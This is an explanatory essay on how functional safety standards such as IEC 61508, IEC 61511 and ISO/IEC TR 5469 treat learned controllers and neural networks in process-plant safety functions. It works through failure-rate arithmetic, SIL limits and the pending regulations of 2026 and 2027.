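In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Braband and Schäbe, two safety assessors from the German rail industry, give 3 million failure-free hours as the minimum for accepting a system at SIL 1 on its operating record, and 300 million at SIL 4. By the rule of three, 3 million hours supports a failure rate of at most 1 in a million per hour, the strict end of the SIL 1 band, and 300 million supports at most 1 in 100 million per hour, the lenient end of SIL 4. They add that such totals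 are hard to reach in practice.

A learned controller that keeps the reactor at 150 °C normally has no SIL, because the SIS provides the protection, but the controller's failures determine how often the SIS has to act. IEC 61511, which adapts IEC 61508 to the process industry, therefore limits what a plant owner may assume about the ordinary control system. According to the consultancy Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast*, the owner may not claim a rate below one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. Brazendale's *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector* (1995) describes a draft of IEC 61508 that already had a similar limit of one in ten years. That limit applied unless engineers had put the control system through the standard's own process.

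Suppose the reactor's SIS fails on one demand in 100. If the control system fails once in 100,000 hours, the lowest rate the owner may claim, both would fail together about once in 1,100 years. The owner still has to support that rate with analysis or experience. One year without a failure of a new learned controller supports only a claim of at most three failures a year. At that rate, an accident could happen as often as once in 33 years. For a controller with little history, the limit on claims therefore allows a much lower failure rate than the evidence supports.

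The ordinary control system can also get credit as a layer of protection, for example if a PID loop in the DCS takes over from the network. Kenexis reports that the standard caps this credit at a factor of ten and requires the layer to be independent of the initiating failure. The podcast's presenter does not count a hot standby in the DCS as redundancy. Ariane 5 illustrates the problem, because its backup inertial reference unit ran the same software as the primary and failed from the same fault.

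### Prescribed methods

The numbers in the table work well for hardware that wears out. Engineers cannot calculate a failure rate for a missing check in the same way, so for systematic faults IEC 61508 prescribes how people should work. Its tables grade each technique for every SIL as mandatory, highly recommended, recommended, not recommended, or having no recommendation for or against. A team that leaves out a highly recommended technique has to explain why.

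For a new program, Lundteigen lists a strongly typed programming language as highly recommended at every level, along with avoiding hard-to-verify features such as pointers and recursion. Automatic analysis of error-prone code becomes highly recommended at SIL 3 and 4. Manufacturers turn such recommendations into rules for their customers. ABB's safety controllers let programmers write safety functions in a text-based language, but the editor does not allow loops. This rules out endless loops like the one that occurred when a robot tried to bring a large angle back into range.

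Accidents give some support to the emphasis on working methods. Brazendale, of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, reported an analysis of 34 control-system incidents, which suggested that inadequate specification was the root cause of most of them. Testing the finished program against the same specification would not have found those mistakes. Brazendale says the sample was too small for firm conclusions.

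However, a team that follows every development method recommended for SIL 3 has not measured a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still disagreed about what such a team could claim. They see good practice as evidence that a program has no faults. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also recommends statistical testing, most strongly at SIL 4, although its own guidance concedes that very high reliability is extremely difficult to demonstrate this way. At SIL 4, a team would need 30,000 demands or 34,000 years of operation without a failure.

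### The entry on artificial intelligence

In the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, still in force in December 2026, a table of software design techniques lists "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" as "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. The standard makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1, as *AI at work* (2021) points out. People often say that the standard bans AI. Lundteigen writes that the 2010 edition does not permit AI, but also explains that "not recommended" means a strong warning, and that a team may still use the technique if it can justify doing so.

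Braband and Schäbe argue that the entry, like the neighbouring one on dynamic reconfiguration, concerns systems that change themselves after a fault, and not a network that computes a safety function from the start. They have a good case on the wording, but the reasons behind the entry apply to such a network too. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) lists them: AI may make it harder to show that software meets its specification, contains no design faults, is simple enough to understand, behaves predictably and can be tested. A network's specification is largely implicit in its training data, as Lundteigen observes, so a reviewer has little to compare the network with.

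### The rules at the end of 2026

International standards bodies have started to write explicit rules. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report, distinguishes AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. It also sorts AI into three classes. Engineers can develop and check class I with existing safety standards, class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods are known for class III.

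A technical report contains no requirements, so ISO and IEC are preparing a three-part specification with requirements, TS 22440. The proposal for its guidance part covers the same three uses of AI. The part with worked examples was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

The third edition of IEC 61508 is closer to completion. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) lists the final vote on Part 1 as closed on 13 November 2026 and the part as not yet published. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition. The draft of Part 1 that BSI, the British standards body, opened for comment applies to class I algorithms directly and to class II algorithms together with TS 22440. For class III, it offers only a way to rate the hardware that runs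 the algorithm. The invented reactor's two-unit network might qualify for class I or II because engineers can bound its output by hand, while a language model would almost certainly fall into class III.

The route for class II therefore depends on a specification that was unfinished in the spring. According to IEC, the new edition will also revise the guidance on accepting equipment that is "proven in use". This may affect how much weight operating hours carry. Process plants will wait longer for a new edition, because the IEC (2026) package for IEC 61511 still contains the main part from 2016, with an amendment from 2017.

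The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and whose behaviour evolves wholly or partly by itself. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, was to impose duties on AI safety components in regulated products from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone them by up to a year.

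In December 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies abroad published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance for owners of plants and other infrastructure. The agencies advise that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in operational technology, and ask owners to keep human oversight and fail-safe mechanisms. Nuclear rules are at least as strict. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* lists the nuclear software standard IEC 60880 among those that exclude AI at high integrity levels.

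### Should a network hold the trip?

*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that AI models are typically designed to be 80 to 99 per cent accurate, and that this is one reason why railway operators do not use AI for the most critical functions. A network that made one decision a second and was right 99 per cent of the time would be wrong 36 times an hour on average. Many wrong decisions would be harmless or last only a second, so accuracy does not convert directly into a rate of dangerous failures. But even the least demanding SIL allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours.

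A network would also add little to a simple trip. The reactor's SIS compares a temperature with 180 °C, and anyone can check that comparison. The British study group recommended avoiding unnecessary complexity and keeping the most critical functions well apart from everything else. It also warned that only "quite modest" software reliability can be demonstrated, and that safety cases should not require more.

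The argument for allowing AI is strongest where no simple rule exists. A mobile warehouse robot, for example, has to recognise people, which it cannot do with a threshold on one measurement. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) argues that tables of methods for each SIL are poorly suited to machine learning. It proposes assurance cases instead, in which engineers argue for each application that their chosen measures are sufficient. For a small network in a plant, such a case could combine a proof over the network's whole operating range, tests on recorded upsets and an independent conventional trip. The weakness of this approach is that it depends on the assessors' judgement, with fewer fixed rules to constrain them.

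Braband and Schäbe suggest treating a trained network as a statistical model with a known error rate, and assigning it part of the permitted failures. They illustrate this with a classifier that separates two groups by one measurement. The same calculation can be applied to a detector for runaway reactions. Suppose the measured temperature rise averages 0.02 °C per second in normal operation and 0.2 in a runaway, with a standard deviation of 0.03 in both cases. If both follow a bell curve, a threshold of 0.11 misses one runaway reading in 740, which looks like SIL 2. It also gives a false alarm on one normal reading in 740, or about five an hour at one reading per second. Raising the threshold to 0.14 reduces false alarms to about one every nine hours, but the detector then misses one runaway reading in 44.

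The example is easy because both distributions are known, and Braband and Schäbe say the same of their own example. In a real plant, engineers would have to show that the model fits and that the training data are representative, but few plants have recorded many runaways. Measuring the error rate directly means applying the rule of three again. If a SIL 2 function may fail once in a million hours and half of that rate is allotted to the network, the owner needs six million hours without an error, or almost 700 years. Braband and Schäbe therefore expect assessors to spend most of their effort on analysing the model.

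For most process plants, the second of ISO/IEC's three arrangements avoids the difficulty. The network controls the plant and a conventional safety function protects it, so engineers can assess that function under existing standards. ENEOS Materials kept its interlocks at Yokkaichi for the same purpose. The owner still has to justify the demand rate that the network places on the safety function, and a few years without a demand are weak evidence that the rate is low.
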